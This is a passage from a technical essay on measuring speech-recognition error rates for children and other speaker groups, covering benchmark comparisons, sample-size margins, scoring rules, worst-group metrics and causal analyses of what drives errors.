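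The accented group has a similar problem. Tay and colleagues describe it as non-native English, but 12.4% of it is Canadian and 12.1% Australian. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice software, warns that mixing regional native accents with second-language speech hides the harder cases. When it separated the two, the ten best recognisers had error rates of 6.6% to 13.0% on non-native speakers and 4.4% to 7.0% on native ones. So WildASR's 2.2% to 6.8% probably understates recognisers' difficulty with second-language English, though even 13% is well below the best recogniser's 18.2% on children.

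The English child set is also small, with 300 clips of a few seconds each. If the error rate on individual clips has a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the average over 300 clips has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, or more if many clips come from the same few children. That is precise enough to show that recognisers do worse on children than on the other two groups, but not that Nova 2, at 27.4%, is better on children than Scribe V1, at 29.3%.

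### Children and older adults from the same source

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected both age groups in the same way. They took spontaneous conversation from YouTube videos, had a professional company transcribe it, and assembled about ten hours each of English-speaking children, English-speaking older adults, Chinese children and Chinese older adults. They also gathered ten hours for each of six English accents, of which Scottish proved the hardest for most recognisers. These are some of their results, again with character error rates for Chinese:

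| Recogniser | Children, English | Older, English | Scottish English | Children, Chinese | Older, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio 3.1 ASR Flash | 17.9% | 14.2% | not tested | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 18.3% | 13.5% | 24.3% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 20.6% | 15.3% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 23.7% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 21.2% | 16.7% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.1% | 19.7% | 34.4% | 31.2% | 26.0% |
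| Scribe v2 | 27.8% | 20.4% | 36.4% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 35.9% | 36.9% | 43.6% | 33.6% | 36.0% |

Whisper Large v3 appears in both benchmarks. Its error rate on English-speaking children is nearly the same in each, 21.7% in WildASR and 21.2% here, but its error rate on older adults rises from 0.2% to 16.7%. The ratio of the children's error rate to the older adults' therefore falls from over a hundred to about 1.3, almost entirely because the older adults' recordings are harder here. These results support WildASR's figure for children but not its large gap between children and older adults.

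Thirteen of the fourteen recognisers that Tu and colleagues tested in English made more errors on children's speech than on older adults', typically about a third more. The exception, GPT-4o Transcribe, did badly on both groups. In Chinese, the best recognisers had almost no gap. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for example, had error rates of 9.3% on children and 9.1% on older adults.

Every recogniser that Tu and colleagues ran on both sets made more errors on Scottish English than on English-speaking children. The Scottish speakers have adult voices and mostly speak English as a first language, so factors other than a child's voice can also push error rates above 20%. However, the topics and sound quality of the videos may differ between the two sets, and the Scottish speakers may use dialect words that are rare in a recogniser's training data.

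GigaSpeechBench doesn't give the children's ages, and a child who talks at length in a YouTube video is probably older and more fluent than the average preschooler. It also has no matching set of young and middle-aged adults, so it compares children with another difficult group rather than with the speakers that recognisers handle best.

*Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) compares children with ordinary adults from a single corpus. The speakers were recorded lying in a medical scanner, and the researchers tried several ways of removing the scanner's noise. With one of these methods, a Qwen3 recogniser had a WER of 33.3% on children aged about six to eight and 8.3% on adults, a fourfold difference. The corpus had only fourteen speakers, three of them adults, so much of that gap could come from those three having clear voices. The paper also cautions that the groups differed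 in more than age.

### Children under six

In June 2025, DrivenData tested two recognisers on three collections of preschool speech (JIBO Kids, Ellis Weismer and Cameron). The children were all under six, and the word error rate (WER) ranged from 40% to 76%. The leading recognisers at the time had a WER of 6% to 7% on adult test sets.

The two recognisers were OpenAI's Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper further trained on a small amount of children's speech. The range therefore includes results from a recogniser adapted to children. If the extra training helped, Whisper's own results lie towards the upper end.

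WildASR's error rates for English-speaking children ranged from 18.2% to 29.4%, all well below DrivenData's lowest figure. Age is the most likely reason, since error rates fall steeply from kindergarten through the early school grades, but this is hard to check because Tay and colleagues do not give the ages of their English-speaking children. Their Chinese children were three to five, and six of the seven recognisers had error rates between 39.9% and 65.1% on them, close to DrivenData's range. This is only weak support for the age explanation, because those recognisers did nearly as badly on Chinese adults.

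The recordings differ too. Tay and colleagues removed clips with heavy background noise, and one of their two English sources includes sentences written in advance. In one of their clips a child says "he was searching for him everywhere", which is longer and more regular than most of what a four-year-old says in conversation. Model size may also explain some of the gap. WildASR used the large Whisper, while DrivenData's later charts use the medium one, and the June 2025 test may have used the medium one too.

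Error rates can differ greatly between sets of recordings, even when the children are of similar ages. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an unadapted Whisper large-v2 on two Dutch corpora of children reading aloud. WER was 16.9% on JASMIN, which has children aged 7 to 11 and little background noise, and 77.6% on DART, which has third-graders, who fall within JASMIN's age range.

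DART is noisier, with microphones of varying quality. More than 90% of the clips that Lathouwers and colleagues scored from it are single words, while about 90% of JASMIN's are sentences. Reading mistakes do not seem to explain the difference, because the children misread something in only 20% of the scored DART clips and in more than half of JASMIN's read clips. (A sentence does offer more chances to slip than a single word.)

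The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Lathouwers and colleagues also counted the share of clips with at least one error, which was 58% on JASMIN and 76% on DART. DART's rate is about 1.3 times JASMIN's by that measure, but 4.6 times by WER. A single mistake is enough for a clip of any length to count as having an error, but it raises WER far more when the clip is one word long. Preschoolers produce many very short utterances, so their WERs will tend to be higher than older children's even if a recogniser gets the same share of their utterances fully right.

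### Can people understand the recordings?

Words that nobody could make out shouldn't count against a recogniser. DrivenData compares its results with a WER of 8% to 10% for professional human transcribers, but that figure comes from Radford and colleagues' tests on recordings of adults, so it doesn't show how well professionals would transcribe a three-year-old.

Tay and colleagues tested people on WildASR. Independent annotators reviewed samples in random order, without knowing where they came from, and had an average error rate of 4.7%. That is much lower than any recogniser's rate on the children, but it covers the whole benchmark, including adults recorded through simulated telephones and echoing rooms. Only about 2% of WildASR's clips are of children (1,300 of roughly 63,000, counting each distorted version of a clip separately). If the annotators heard clips in that proportion, they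 could have got half of the children's words wrong and raised the overall average by only about one point.

People can probably understand the children in WildASR, because Tay and colleagues discarded unintelligible recordings and checked the remaining transcripts by hand. Tu and colleagues also excluded speech that their annotators could not understand. The high error rates in these two benchmarks are therefore not mainly due to unintelligible recordings. For the same reason, the benchmarks probably understate the error rates recognisers would have in a nursery, where nobody filters out unintelligible speech.

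Two Dutch studies compared recognisers and people directly. Huisman, Popa and colleagues tested native Dutch listeners and several recognisers on speech from children, older adults and speakers of Flemish (*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, July 2026). The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better.

For a thesis completed in January, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, the same first author (Huisman, 2026) selected 40 utterances from JASMIN in which children aged 7 to 11 talk to a machine. Twenty adults listened to them in a quiet room through good headphones and typed what they heard. Their WER was 17.6%. Google's Telephony recogniser scored 12.8%, and a recogniser trained on about 690 hours from a general corpus of spoken Dutch scored 18.5%.

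Neither recogniser differed significantly from the listeners, but a test on only 40 sentences could easily miss a sizeable difference. The averages and test statistics in the thesis imply a 95% confidence interval ranging from Google doing about 9 points better than the listeners to about 2 points worse. Individual children also affected the results strongly. Listeners got 81% of the words wrong in one nine-year-old's sentence, and the sentence with the second-highest error rate came from the same child.

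Ten of the listeners were parents or carers of a Dutch-speaking child, and they did no better than the other ten (18.0% and 17.2%). Huisman suggests that knowing one's own child's speech may not help much with an unfamiliar child's, and that clips of a second or two give little context. Children of this age may also speak clearly enough that experience adds little.

These listeners made nearly four times as many errors as the annotators in WildASR because they were volunteers from Huisman's social circle and could play each clip only once. They also left out many more words than the recognisers did, perhaps because people tend to write nothing when they are unsure, while a recogniser outputs its best guess. Trained transcribers made the reference transcripts and a second transcriber checked them, so careful people could clearly work out more of the words. The 17.6% reflects what an untrained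 adult catches on one hearing, not the limit of what is audible.

That is still a useful standard, since a person in conversation usually hears a sentence once too. By that standard, good recognisers seem to have roughly matched people on Dutch schoolchildren in quiet recordings. JASMIN has no children under seven, so the result does not extend to the ages at which recognisers do worst. Huisman and colleagues also found that their conclusions depended on the test set, because the recognisers' results on the clips used in the listening test differed from those on the full JASMIN sets.

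### How far results have moved

In 2024, Fan, Shankar and Alwan published a benchmark of speech foundation models on children's speech. They compared models trained on transcribed recordings with models that first learn from untranscribed audio, and examined how model size, training method and dataset affect the results. Feng and colleagues count it among several benchmarks that consistently found recognisers trained on adults to be much less accurate on children.

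Whisper Large v3 came out in 2023 and provides a baseline for measuring progress since then. On the English-speaking children in GigaSpeechBench, the best recogniser of 2026 had an error rate of 17.9%, compared with Whisper's 21.2%, or about 15% fewer errors. On Chinese children, the best error rate was 9.3%, compared with Whisper's 26.0%, or 64% fewer errors. Recent progress on children has therefore been large in Chinese but modest in English. Whisper also ranked second of seven on English-speaking children in WildASR, ahead of several newer commercial recognisers.

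Progress on standard test sets has been faster. The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks recognisers by their average WER on mostly adult recordings. DrivenData took its figure of 6% to 7% for leading recognisers from this leaderboard in June 2025, and by November 2026 the best systems were at about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). If the leaderboard's test sets stayed much the same, WER fell by roughly a third in a year and a half. The difference in progress may be between polished test sets and everyday recordings more than between adults and children, because the best score on GigaSpeechBench's older adults is only 19% below Whisper's, much like the improvement for children.

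The same paper puts the best recognisers of 2005 at a WER of around 20% to 30%. Most current recognisers still have a WER in or above that range on English-speaking children.

The newest system in these comparisons is Qwen Audio 3.1 ASR Flash, part of a family of recognisers that Alibaba described in the autumn of 2026. Its error rate of 17.9% is the best result for English-speaking children in GigaSpeechBench, but only 0.35 points better than that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an earlier model that anyone can download. On the older English speakers, the newer model did slightly worse than the earlier one.

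## How to measure errors for one group of speakers

An average over all users can improve while a recogniser gets worse for children. Take an invented test set in which adults supply 95% of the words, with a WER of 5%, and children supply the other 5%, with a WER of 30%. The pooled WER weights each group by its words:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.75% + 1.5% = 6.25%

Cutting the adults' WER from 5% to 4% lowers the pooled WER by 0.95 points, while cutting the children's from 30% to 15% lowers it by only 0.75 points. A developer who optimises the pooled WER will therefore choose the small gain for adults over the large one for children. They would also accept a change that cut the adults' WER to 4% but raised the children's to 45%, because the pooled WER would still fall, to 6.05%, and it would stop improving only if the children's WER reached 49%.

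Children's short utterances further reduce their weight in an error rate pooled over all words. If children's clips average four words and adults' clips average fifteen, children can account for about one clip in six but only 5% of the words. A test set can therefore contain many recordings of children that have little effect on the overall error rate.

An average over children can also hide high error rates in one group of them. Flasterstein and colleagues published the experiment logs of Kotaro Watanabe, who won the word track of DrivenData's competition. In one experiment, he adapted a recogniser called Parakeet to children's speech. This cut its WER from 32.0% to 23.5% on the public test set, but only from 56.8% to 56.1% on noisy recordings. A school that saw only the public score would have expected about a quarter fewer errors, but would have seen almost no improvement in a loud classroom.

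### Which children?

Wetstone (2026), in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids*, gives the full results of DrivenData's mid-2025 tests of Whisper and KidWhisper. Word error rate (WER) was 13% to 17% for pupils in grades 3 to 5 and 70% to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. If the rates for the two groups were 15% and 73%, a test set with 90% of its words from the older pupils would give an overall WER of 21%, and an even split would give 44%.

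Age bands should be narrow where errors fall quickly with age and can be wider where errors level off. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports the highest error rates at ages four to seven, with performance beginning to stabilise after ten and matching adults' at around 12 or 13. DrivenData's bands (3–4, 5–7, 8–11, and 12 and over) roughly fit this pattern. The right width also depends on the intended use. The maker of a preschool reading game needs separate figures for three-year-olds and four-year-olds, while one band might be enough for a secondary school. Developers should set the bands before they see any results, since moving a boundary by a year can hide a high error rate by averaging it with lower ones.

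Recordings often lack labels for the speakers' age, gender or dialect. My Science Tutor (MyST), a collection of recordings of 1,371 pupils talking to a virtual tutor, gives no age or gender for individual pupils (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Kid-Whisper*). Of the four collections that Wetstone used, only Cameron, in which children aged three to five tell stories, labels each child's dialect. Half of its 40 children speak African American English. Whisper's WER was 73% on them and 55% on the others. KidWhisper, which had extra training on children's speech, had WERs of 66% and 49%, so the gap between the groups barely changed.

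Age and dialect may also compound each other's effect on errors. Many speakers of African American English simplify the consonants at the end of a word like "test", and so do many small children of any dialect, so a recogniser may have even less information to work with when a small child speaks African American English. The Learning Agency expects errors to compound in this way but also calls for more systematic research. Testing whether the gap in errors between two dialects is wider among younger children requires at least four groups, younger and older children in each dialect.

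There are too many combinations of traits to report them all. Four age bands, two dialects, children with and without a speech disorder, and quiet and noisy rooms make 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 groups, or about one child per group in the Cameron collection. A sensible plan is to report each trait separately and add a few combinations chosen in advance, either because there is reason to expect their effects to compound or because the software will serve those children. For a preschool screening tool, results for three-year-olds with speech disorders are more useful than results for teenagers in noisy rooms.

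"Speech disorder" also covers very different conditions. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* includes dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), stuttering and the articulation problems that come with hearing loss, among others. All the recognisers it tested made substantial errors. But stuttering mainly adds repeated sounds and words, while dysarthria blurs sounds, so a combined error rate would be a poor measure of how well a recogniser handles either.

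DrivenData's recognisers, pasketti-word and pasketti-phonetic, come with model cards, which describe a model's training data, evaluation and limits. DrivenData says the cards break performance down by speech pathology, race, setting, sex and source corpus. The breakdown by corpus helps readers check whether an apparent effect of age is really an effect of one collection's microphones, since recordings of children of different ages often come from different collections. Race is a poor substitute for dialect, because not every Black child speaks African American English. A recogniser could have an acceptable average error rate for Black children by working well for those who don't speak it, while working badly for those who do.

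### How many children are enough?

The Cameron collection has 11,364 utterances from 40 children, about 284 each. Utterances from the same child tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognize. For example, a child who fronts velars does so in many utterances. Treating the utterances as independent therefore makes a result look far more certain than it is.

To see by how much, let b be the standard deviation of the children's own error rates around their group's average, and w the standard deviation of one child's clips around that child's rate. With k children and m clips of similar length from each, the standard error of the group's average is:

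√(b²/k + w²/km)

More clips shrink only the second term. Suppose b is 15 points and w is 60, both invented but not outlandish for preschoolers. These are the resulting 95% margins of error:

| Children | Clips per child | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 284 | ±7.2 points |
| 20 | 2,840 | ±7.0 points |
| 40 | 284 | ±4.9 points |
| 7 | 284 | ±14.3 points |

Treating the 5,680 clips in the top row as independent would give a margin of ±1.6 points, less than a quarter of the real one. Recording ten times as much speech from the same 20 children barely narrows the margin, while doubling the number of children narrows it a lot. The last row approximates one age band when 20 children are divided into three single-year bands.

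A comparison between two groups is even less certain, because both averages can be off. Under the same assumptions, Whisper's 18-point dialect gap on the Cameron children has a margin of about 10 points, so the true gap could be from 8 to 28 points. If the children differ more from one another, with b at 25 points, the range widens to between 2 and 34. Twenty children per group are therefore enough to support the claim that Whisper does worse on African American English in recordings like these, but too few to establish whether the gap is modest or enormous, let alone to show that KidWhisper's 17-point gap is an improvement on Whisper's 18. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 75 children in each group.

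A computer can estimate the uncertainty without guessing b and w by resampling the speakers. For a group of 20, the program draws 20 children at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the clips of every child it draws, divides their total errors by their total words, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only 20 children, this interval is about a tenth too narrow, so it is best read as a minimum. To compare two recognisers, the program applies both to the same draw each time and records the difference. This usually gives a narrower interval than resampling separately for each recogniser, since a child who is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

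Resampling cannot correct an error rate measured on children whose speech was also used to train the recogniser. Attia and colleagues found that an earlier attempt to adapt Whisper to MyST had used some of the same speakers for training and testing. In *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, the competitor ZFTurbo reports a WER of 10.05% on recordings set aside from the competition's training data and 20.37% on the organisers' hidden test. Speakers shared between the training and set-aside recordings could explain part of that difference, although the hidden test may just have been harder.

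A recogniser can learn the peculiarities of a test set even when the training and test data share no speakers. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird examined clips of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain mistakes. Some recognisers reproduced those mistakes 18% to 30% of the time instead of transcribing what the speaker said. The effect often weakened on new recordings, so the recognisers had apparently learnt to identify the test set by its sound. Lebryk and colleagues recommend dividing training and test data by speaker, date or similar information instead of at random. This matters especially for children's speech, because researchers reuse the same few collections so often.

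### Comparisons that mislead

Error rates may differ between two groups because the groups were asked to say different things. In the CSLU Kids corpus, error rates jump between grades 5 and 6. This may be because the older pupils mostly say single words, since children are unlikely to become harder to understand at eleven.

There is also no fixed correction for the type of task. Attia and colleagues ran ten versions of Whisper on both parts of CSLU Kids, the scripted prompts and the spontaneous speech. The largest and newest version had a WER of 17.2% on the prompts and 29.4% on the spontaneous speech. The smallest did worse on the prompts, with 75.0% compared with 57.0% on the spontaneous speech. If younger children had read the prompts and older ones had spoken spontaneously, the small model's WER would have seemed to fall sharply with age, while the large model's would have seemed to rise.

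Comparing groups across collections can be misleading. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* lists a WER for Whisper of 74% on British children who are native English speakers and 30% on Swedish children who are not. Growing up with English is very unlikely to make a child harder to understand, so the recordings must differ in some other way.

One set of hard recordings can also distort the error rate for a single age band. On DrivenData's chart of results by age, Whisper does poorly on children aged 12 and over, the group whose voices are closest to adults'. DrivenData explains that this band consists of particularly hard recordings of individual speech sounds. A recogniser built to write down words has no obvious correct output for a sound like "sss". Yet pasketti-word has its lowest error rate on this band, at 5%, perhaps because it learnt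 from similar recordings how the transcribers wrote such sounds. Neither result is much evidence of how well either recogniser would transcribe a teenager in conversation.

Cleaning the test data can change a group's score as much as changing the recogniser. Attia and colleagues found MyST transcripts attached to the wrong recordings, so they ran Whisper on everything and removed any file with a WER above 50%. They also removed files of one or two words, which lack the context to distinguish "to" from "two". These steps removed 2.5 of the test set's 28.1 hours and cut Whisper's WER from 26.2% to 14.2%. Wrong transcripts should be removed, but a filter based on the recogniser's own errors will also remove some correctly transcribed recordings that it failed to recognise, and a subgroup evaluation needs to count those failures. Having a person check the flagged files would distinguish wrong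 transcripts from recognition errors.

### One sentence, two right answers

The scoring rule can decide whether an output is right at all. Suppose a child says "um I I want the wabbit". The verbatim transcript has all six words, and the intended one, "I want the rabbit", has four. Here is how two possible outputs score:

| Output | WER against the verbatim transcript | WER against the intended transcript |
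|---|---|---|
| "I want the rabbit" | 3 errors in 6 words, 50% | 0% |
| "um I I want the wabbit" | 0% | 3 errors in 4 words, 75% |

A game that has to fetch the rabbit needs the first output, while a speech therapist needs the second. If the scorer deletes "um" before comparing the transcripts, as Whisper's standardising rules do, the 50% falls to 40% and the 75% falls to 50% with no change to either recogniser.

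DrivenData's competition addressed these two needs separately, with a word track and a phonetic track. The phonetic track required transcripts of the sounds themselves in the International Phonetic Alphabet, including any "uh".

The choice between verbatim and intended transcripts affects some groups much more than others. Suppose a child who stutters says "I I I I want the rabbit", a fluent child says "I want the rabbit", and the recogniser outputs "I want the rabbit" for both. Scored against intended transcripts, it has a WER of 0% for both children. Scored against verbatim transcripts, its WER is still 0% for the fluent child but 43% for the child who stutters, because it deleted three of the seven words. Attia and colleagues note that Whisper tends to leave out hesitations and repetitions, so a verbatim test will show it doing worse on disfluent children even when it transcribes every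 word they meant to say.

Some of the measured error gap between dialects could also come from the transcribers. If a child says "he going home" and the transcriber changes this to "he is going home", a recogniser that writes exactly what the child said is marked wrong. A careful evaluation scores the same outputs under several rules and checks whether the gap remains.

Because WER has no upper limit, a few one-word answers with long invented outputs can also dominate the error count in a small group. The study of children with speech impairments also used match error rate, which divides the errors by the errors plus the correctly recognised words and so never exceeds 100%. By that measure, "firetruck" transcribed as "why do not you wear" scores 100% instead of 500%. However, when every word in the output is wrong, match error rate gives one wrong word the same score as five.

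### Matched comparisons

A matched design compares two groups that are alike in everything the researchers can control, which leaves fewer explanations for a difference in errors. The best-known example is Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 audit, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using audio matched by speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as cited in *Evaluating the Accessibility of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology Across Accent* (2025).

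Koenecke and colleagues then compared identical phrases that speakers from both groups happened to use. The gap was just as large, so word choice and grammar could not account for it, and it must have come from the sound of the speech. The Black speakers came from a collection of African American speech recorded in several places, and the white speakers from interviews in California. The comparison therefore can't show which aspect of the sound was responsible, because region and recording equipment differed along with race.

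*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) narrows this down by taking all its speakers from one collection of Pacific Northwest English. It tests four commercial recognisers on African American, white, ChicanX and Yakama speakers (the Yakama are a Native American people of Washington state). It also links the errors to eleven features of pronunciation, most notably differences in vowel quality.

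Another recent audit, by Lai, van Hell and Lipski, used only read speech, which removes most differences in what people choose to say. According to the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors*, they compared speakers from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania and traced half of the errors on the Tennessee speakers to a vowel shift found across the American South. This is more useful than measuring only the gap between the two groups, because a developer can use it to decide which sounds to collect.

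For children, the Cameron recordings come fairly close to a matched design, because both dialect groups did a storytelling task and were aged three to five. But errors fall so quickly at these ages that a difference of a few months in average age could affect the measured gap. A stronger study would pair each speaker of African American English with a child from the other dialect group of the same sex and age in months, record both in the same room retelling the same picture book, and average the differences within pairs. If the error rates of paired children had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would also shrink the 10-point margin of error on the dialect gap to about 7 points with no extra recordings.

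Researchers can match the groups too closely, though. Comparing children and adults who all speak in sentences of the same length, at the same speed, shows whether children's voices are harder for a recogniser, which is useful to an engineer trying to fix it. But a parent choosing a product wants to know how often it will fail a four-year-old, who really does talk slowly and in short bursts, so the parent needs the error rate from unmatched speech.

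### Aiming at the worst group

Once the groups have separate scores, a developer still has to decide what to improve. One option is to minimise worst-group error, the highest error rate of any group:

worst-group WER = the largest of WER₁, WER₂, …, WER_G

In the invented test set at the start, the highest WER of any group is the children's 30%. With this as the score, improving the adults' WER from 5% to 4% no longer changes the result, while halving the children's WER lowers it to 15%. Minimising this score is also safer than minimising the gap between groups, because a developer could shrink the gap from 25 points to 20 without helping anyone, by letting the adults' WER rise to 10%.

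The main objection is that the worst group in a test often ranks last only by chance. If twelve groups of ten children all had a true WER of 30%, each group's measured rate would have a standard error of about 5 points under the assumptions used above, and the highest of the twelve would be around 38% on average. If the developer then worked on that group and tested again with new children, its rate would probably fall back towards 30% even if the work had achieved nothing. Choosing among many versions of a recogniser by their worst-group score adds to the problem, because it favours a version that did well by chance on a few children. Dividing the speakers into smaller groups increases these effects of chance.

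This is a good argument against using the raw maximum, but it does not justify going back to the average. A developer can set a minimum number of speakers for a group to count towards the target, and merge smaller groups with their nearest neighbours. The published results should still show the small groups, with their wide intervals, because a group left out of the target for lack of speakers may be the one that most needs more recordings. It also helps to choose the model on one set of children and report its score on another.

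Some groups may have high error rates that no recogniser could bring down. Flasterstein and colleagues say that background talk and noise make classroom recordings especially difficult for people as well as for models. If careful transcribers miss 30% of the words in one group's recordings and 5% in another's, a recogniser with a 35% error rate on the first group has less room to improve than one with a 25% error rate on the second. The better target is therefore the group whose error rate most exceeds the human error rate. Measuring human error requires paying people to transcribe some of every group's recordings a second time.

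## Which differences cause the errors

Many features of speech change together as children grow, so a developer who knows that a recogniser does badly on five-year-olds still doesn't know what to fix. Overviews such as the one by Barbaro and colleagues list these differences without showing how much each contributes to the errors.

An invented example shows how the correlation with age can mislead. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 40% on single words and 20% on sentences, regardless of the speaker's voice. Single words make up 80% of the five-year-olds' recordings but only 20% of the ten-year-olds', and the rest are sentences. The average WER per recording is then 36% for the younger children and 24% for the older ones. A plot of errors against pitch would show more errors for higher voices, even though pitch has no effect. Age is a confounder because it influences both the voice and the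 length of the utterance, which makes voice and errors correlated.

### The jump between grades 5 and 6

The CSLU Kids corpus contains a real example of this problem. Singh and colleagues ran four recognisers on its scripted recordings of children from kindergarten (age five to six) to grade 10 (age 15 to 16). One of them, HuBERT, is similar in design to wav2vec 2.0 and was also trained mostly on untranscribed audio.

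| Recogniser | Kindergarten | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (small) | 84.6% | 18.7% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| HuBERT | 71.6% | 20.8% | 53.3% | 45.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 66.8% | 22.3% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| MMS | 122.4% | 57.3% | 193.3% | 150.9% |

WER falls steeply up to grade 5, then rises sharply in grade 6. The speakers are only a year older, but from grade 6 on the script consists mainly of single words. The deletion rates also reflect this change. All four recognisers delete some words in every grade up to 5, but from grade 6 on their deletion rates are zero to one decimal place. A recogniser can delete a single-word reference only by producing no output.

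On short clips, wav2vec 2.0's WER nearly triples, while Whisper's rises by about 60%. Wav2vec 2.0 has no text decoder, so the problem with short clips can't be limited to recognisers that use the preceding words. Singh and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are affected more because they were trained to fill gaps using the surrounding sound, and a single word provides very little of it.

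*Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Without adaptation, Whisper had a higher WER at ages 11 to 15 than at ages 8 to 10. The paper suggests Whisper's undisclosed training data as a reason but can't pinpoint the cause. A change of script like the one in CSLU Kids could produce the same pattern.

### An assumed map of causes

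Singh and colleagues then tried to separate the causes statistically. CSLU Kids has about 1,100 children, and their test set has 42,521 recordings from 993 of them. For each recording they had the child's age and gender and the number of words, and they calculated three more variables:

- Noise, as the ratio of speech to background sound.
- Vocabulary difficulty, from how rarely the words occur in six collections of text, such as news articles and film reviews.
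- Pronunciation, from a measure called goodness of pronunciation.

Goodness of pronunciation uses a speech model to compare the sound the child should have made, p, with the sound that fits the recording best:

GoP(p) = log [ P(p given the audio) / highest P(q given the audio) over all sounds q ]

If a child says "tup" for "cup", the model might give "k" a probability of 0.1 and "t" a probability of 0.8. The score for that sound is log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1. If "k" had been the best match, the score would have been log(1), or 0, the maximum. The researchers averaged the scores for the sounds in each recording and sorted the recordings into low, average or high.

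Next they drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each assumed cause to its effects. Arrows run from age, gender, noise, pronunciation and number of words to each type of error, and from age and vocabulary difficulty to pronunciation. The graph determines which recordings to compare. For example, estimating the effect of age requires holding the number of words constant, which in the invented example means comparing single words only with single words.

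The result for each cause is its average causal effect (ACE):

ACE = average errors if the cause is set to x₁ − average errors if it is set to x₀

"Set" means changed from outside with everything upstream left alone, as in an experiment. A negative effect means that more of the cause brings fewer errors. Singh and colleagues report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, and adding the three gives the effect on WER:

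| Cause | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words | −13.1 | −13.0 | −7.5 | −25.2 |
| Higher age | −6.1 | −7.2 | −5.6 | −9.6 |
| Less noise | −0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −10.0 |
| Better pronunciation | −2.2 | −3.2 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| Gender | +1.8 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.5 |

Utterance length has the largest effect on every recogniser. Age has the second largest on all but MMS, where the effect of noise is slightly larger. Singh and colleagues rank noise and pronunciation next and call the effect of gender negligible. They found much the same order using conditional mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships. By that measure, pronunciation depended more on vocabulary difficulty than on age.

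### How far to trust the estimates

The total effects support the top of that ranking better than the bottom. Gender has a larger total effect on Whisper than noise or pronunciation does, yet Singh and colleagues found no notable difference when they compared boys' and girls' WERs directly. If an effect of two points is negligible for gender, then effects of one to three points for pronunciation and noise don't mean much either. For MMS, better pronunciation even appears to increase errors, which is hard to believe.

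The effect sizes are also hard to compare. The formula suits a cause with two possible values, such as whether a patient gets a treatment. Age covers eleven grades here, and the number of words has its own range, so each effect depends on which two values go into the formula, and a year of age isn't equivalent to an extra word.

A more basic problem is that the graph is an assumption. It has no arrow between age and the number of words, although in CSLU Kids a child's grade largely determines the script. Separating the effects of age and the number of words requires recordings of both younger and older children reading both words and sentences, but there are few sentences from the older pupils. Most of the usable evidence must therefore come from grade 5 and below.

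Age also covers several possible causes of errors. Singh and colleagues label it a physiological factor, but the graph has no separate variables for pitch, formants, speaking rate or how steadily a child sits at the microphone. The arrow from age to errors therefore combines the effects of all these factors, and we would expect a large effect of age whether formants or speaking rate caused the errors.

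The pronunciation score has the opposite weakness, because it may partly reflect the child's anatomy. The score comes from a speech model, and such models are usually trained mainly on adult speech. A seven-year-old's neutral vowel has formants close to those of the vowel in an adult's "head", so a model trained mainly on adult speech could mark down a vowel that the child pronounced correctly. The score may also miss some mispronunciations, since averaging over a whole sentence dilutes the effect of one wrong consonant.

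The same team addressed the first of these objections in a follow-up, *Causal Structure Discovery for Error Diagnostics of Children's ASR* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025), by letting two algorithms draw the graph from the data. Both algorithms remove the arrow between two variables if they become unrelated once others are held constant. One allows for hidden common causes, but both produced the same graph. In that graph, gender has no effect, age affects only substitutions, noise affects only insertions, and pronunciation affects substitutions and insertions. The number of words affects substitutions, deletions and the pronunciation score.

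The learnt graph isn't clearly better than the assumed one. It has no arrow from the number of words to insertions, although the first analysis estimated that effect at 3.5 to 13.2 points and insertions more than triple between grades 5 and 6. It also comes from the same corpus, where grade and script are linked. Both analyses support utterance length and some age-related factor as causes of errors, but neither can identify that factor.

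### Moving a child's formants

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by changing one property of a recording and leaving the rest alone. The oldest method of this kind is vocal tract length normalisation, which undoes the effect of a short vocal tract by rescaling the frequencies:

new frequency = α × old frequency

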